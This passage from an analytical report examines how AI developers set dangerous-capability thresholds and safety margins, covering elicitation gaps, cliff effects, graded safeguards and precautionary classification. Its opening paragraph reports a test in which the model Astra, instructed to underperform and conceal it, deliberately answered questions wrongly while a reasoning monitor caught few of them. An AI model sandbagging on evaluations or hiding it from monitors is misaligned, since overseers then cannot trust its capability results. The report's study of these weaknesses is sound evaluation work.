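OpenAI also found a weakness that affects every below-threshold result. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide the underperformance, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it held back in the other tests. But a decision to clear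 a model is poorly supported if it relies on the monitor to rule out sandbagging.

### How well developers justify their margins

Developers rarely explain why a gap is large enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that thresholds include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly. It found that none of the twelve companies had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this question, at 50%, for linking its security levels to possible threats. Half of the companies scored 10% or less.

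Their reports on individual models weren't much better. Reed and colleagues examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None stated specific results that would have proved its conclusion about the model's capabilities wrong, so a reader can't tell where the cutoff is. None fully described its elicitation either, so outsiders can't estimate how much the score should rise.

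In one case, the form of a test hid an increase in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that relied on the easier version could have concluded that o3 needed no more margin than o1.

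AI Lab Watch gives examples of weak elicitation from the same period. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after counting several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but given differences this large, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should both have published an allowance for missed capability.

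OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra is better than these because it gives numerical cutoffs for biology, explains where most of them came from, and counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model. But it doesn't say how far below a cutoff a score must be. Anthropic is more open about its doubts, as with Mythos 5, but gives fewer numbers that a reader could use to check them. In September, Anthropic also said that a risk assessment reflected greater uncertainty after incidents during its cybersecurity tests. It would be more useful if companies also said how much such uncertainty had widened their margins.

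### The cliff effect

A single cutoff creates a cliff effect, in which a very small change in a score greatly changes a developer's duties. If full safeguards cost $10 million and apply from 50%, one task out of 100 can decide whether the developer has to pay for them. The developer then has a strong reason to dispute the result of that task, but would have hardly any reason to do so if the score were 20% or 80%. Testers therefore face the most pressure when a score is near the cutoff, where their judgement of one task can change which safeguards apply.

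Developers can reduce the effect with graded responses. The costs in this example are invented.

| Score | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24% or less | Ordinary safeguards | none |
| 25% to 34% | More testing and monitoring | $1 million |
| 35% to 49% | Filters, and identity checks for hacking tools | $4 million |
| 50% or more | Full safeguards and a limited release | $10 million |

Moving from 49% to 50% now costs $6 million instead of $10 million, and the model that scored 44% gets some protection before anyone settles whether it has crossed the threshold. But there are now three boundaries to dispute, and with a standard error of five points, most models that score between 25% and 50% will be close enough to one for chance to affect their treatment, though each mistake will usually have smaller consequences.

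Some existing frameworks have steps of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes three levels in Meta's 2025 framework, which call respectively for releasing a model, withholding it and stopping its development. OpenAI graded its release of Astra differently, by giving different users different amounts of help from the same model. That works only while the developer controls access, because everyone has the most capable version once the developer publishes the weights.

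A single cutoff is easier to enforce, but it is of little use if crossing it doesn't correspond to danger or lead to any action. In 2025, xAI said its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and anyone with the test could check whether a model met this limit. The Future of Life Institute points out, however, that the limit wasn't tied to a particular threat or to specific safeguards.

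Graded responses also give a company more discretion. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 policy put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was still low even though the model had saturated many of its tests. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score leaves out, but nobody can say in advance which result would change the decision.

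The best arrangement is probably a fixed threshold for the most burdensome duties, with lighter measures starting well below it. The developer can then respond early without having to argue that the model is already dangerous, and outsiders can still check whether it kept its main commitment. The lighter measures should also take effect automatically. Otherwise, the developer could skip each one as unnecessary and reach the main threshold unprepared.

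### Can constant precaution make a threshold meaningless?

If a company treats every new model as High, the label no longer distinguishes one model from another. Staff may put less effort into tests that can't change the outcome, and users put up with restrictions that nobody has shown to be necessary. A company can also use precaution to avoid admitting that a model can help a novice make a weapon, by saying only that it is treating the model as High.

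This criticism has some basis in OpenAI's record. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, and it still called the classification precautionary for Astra fourteen months later. It had kept the safeguards throughout that time without finding out whether the models met the definition of High.

But a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, and this one did. Once leading models are all near High, it makes sense for High safeguards to become standard and for testers to concentrate on Critical. OpenAI tightened security before it was sure that Astra was Critical, which suggests that habitual precaution at one level needn't make a company careless about the next.

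Precaution becomes a problem when nothing could end it. A developer could avoid this by stating what result would lead it to lift the safeguards, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it, and by setting a deadline for running the trial. OpenAI hasn't said what laboratory result would end its precaution in biology.
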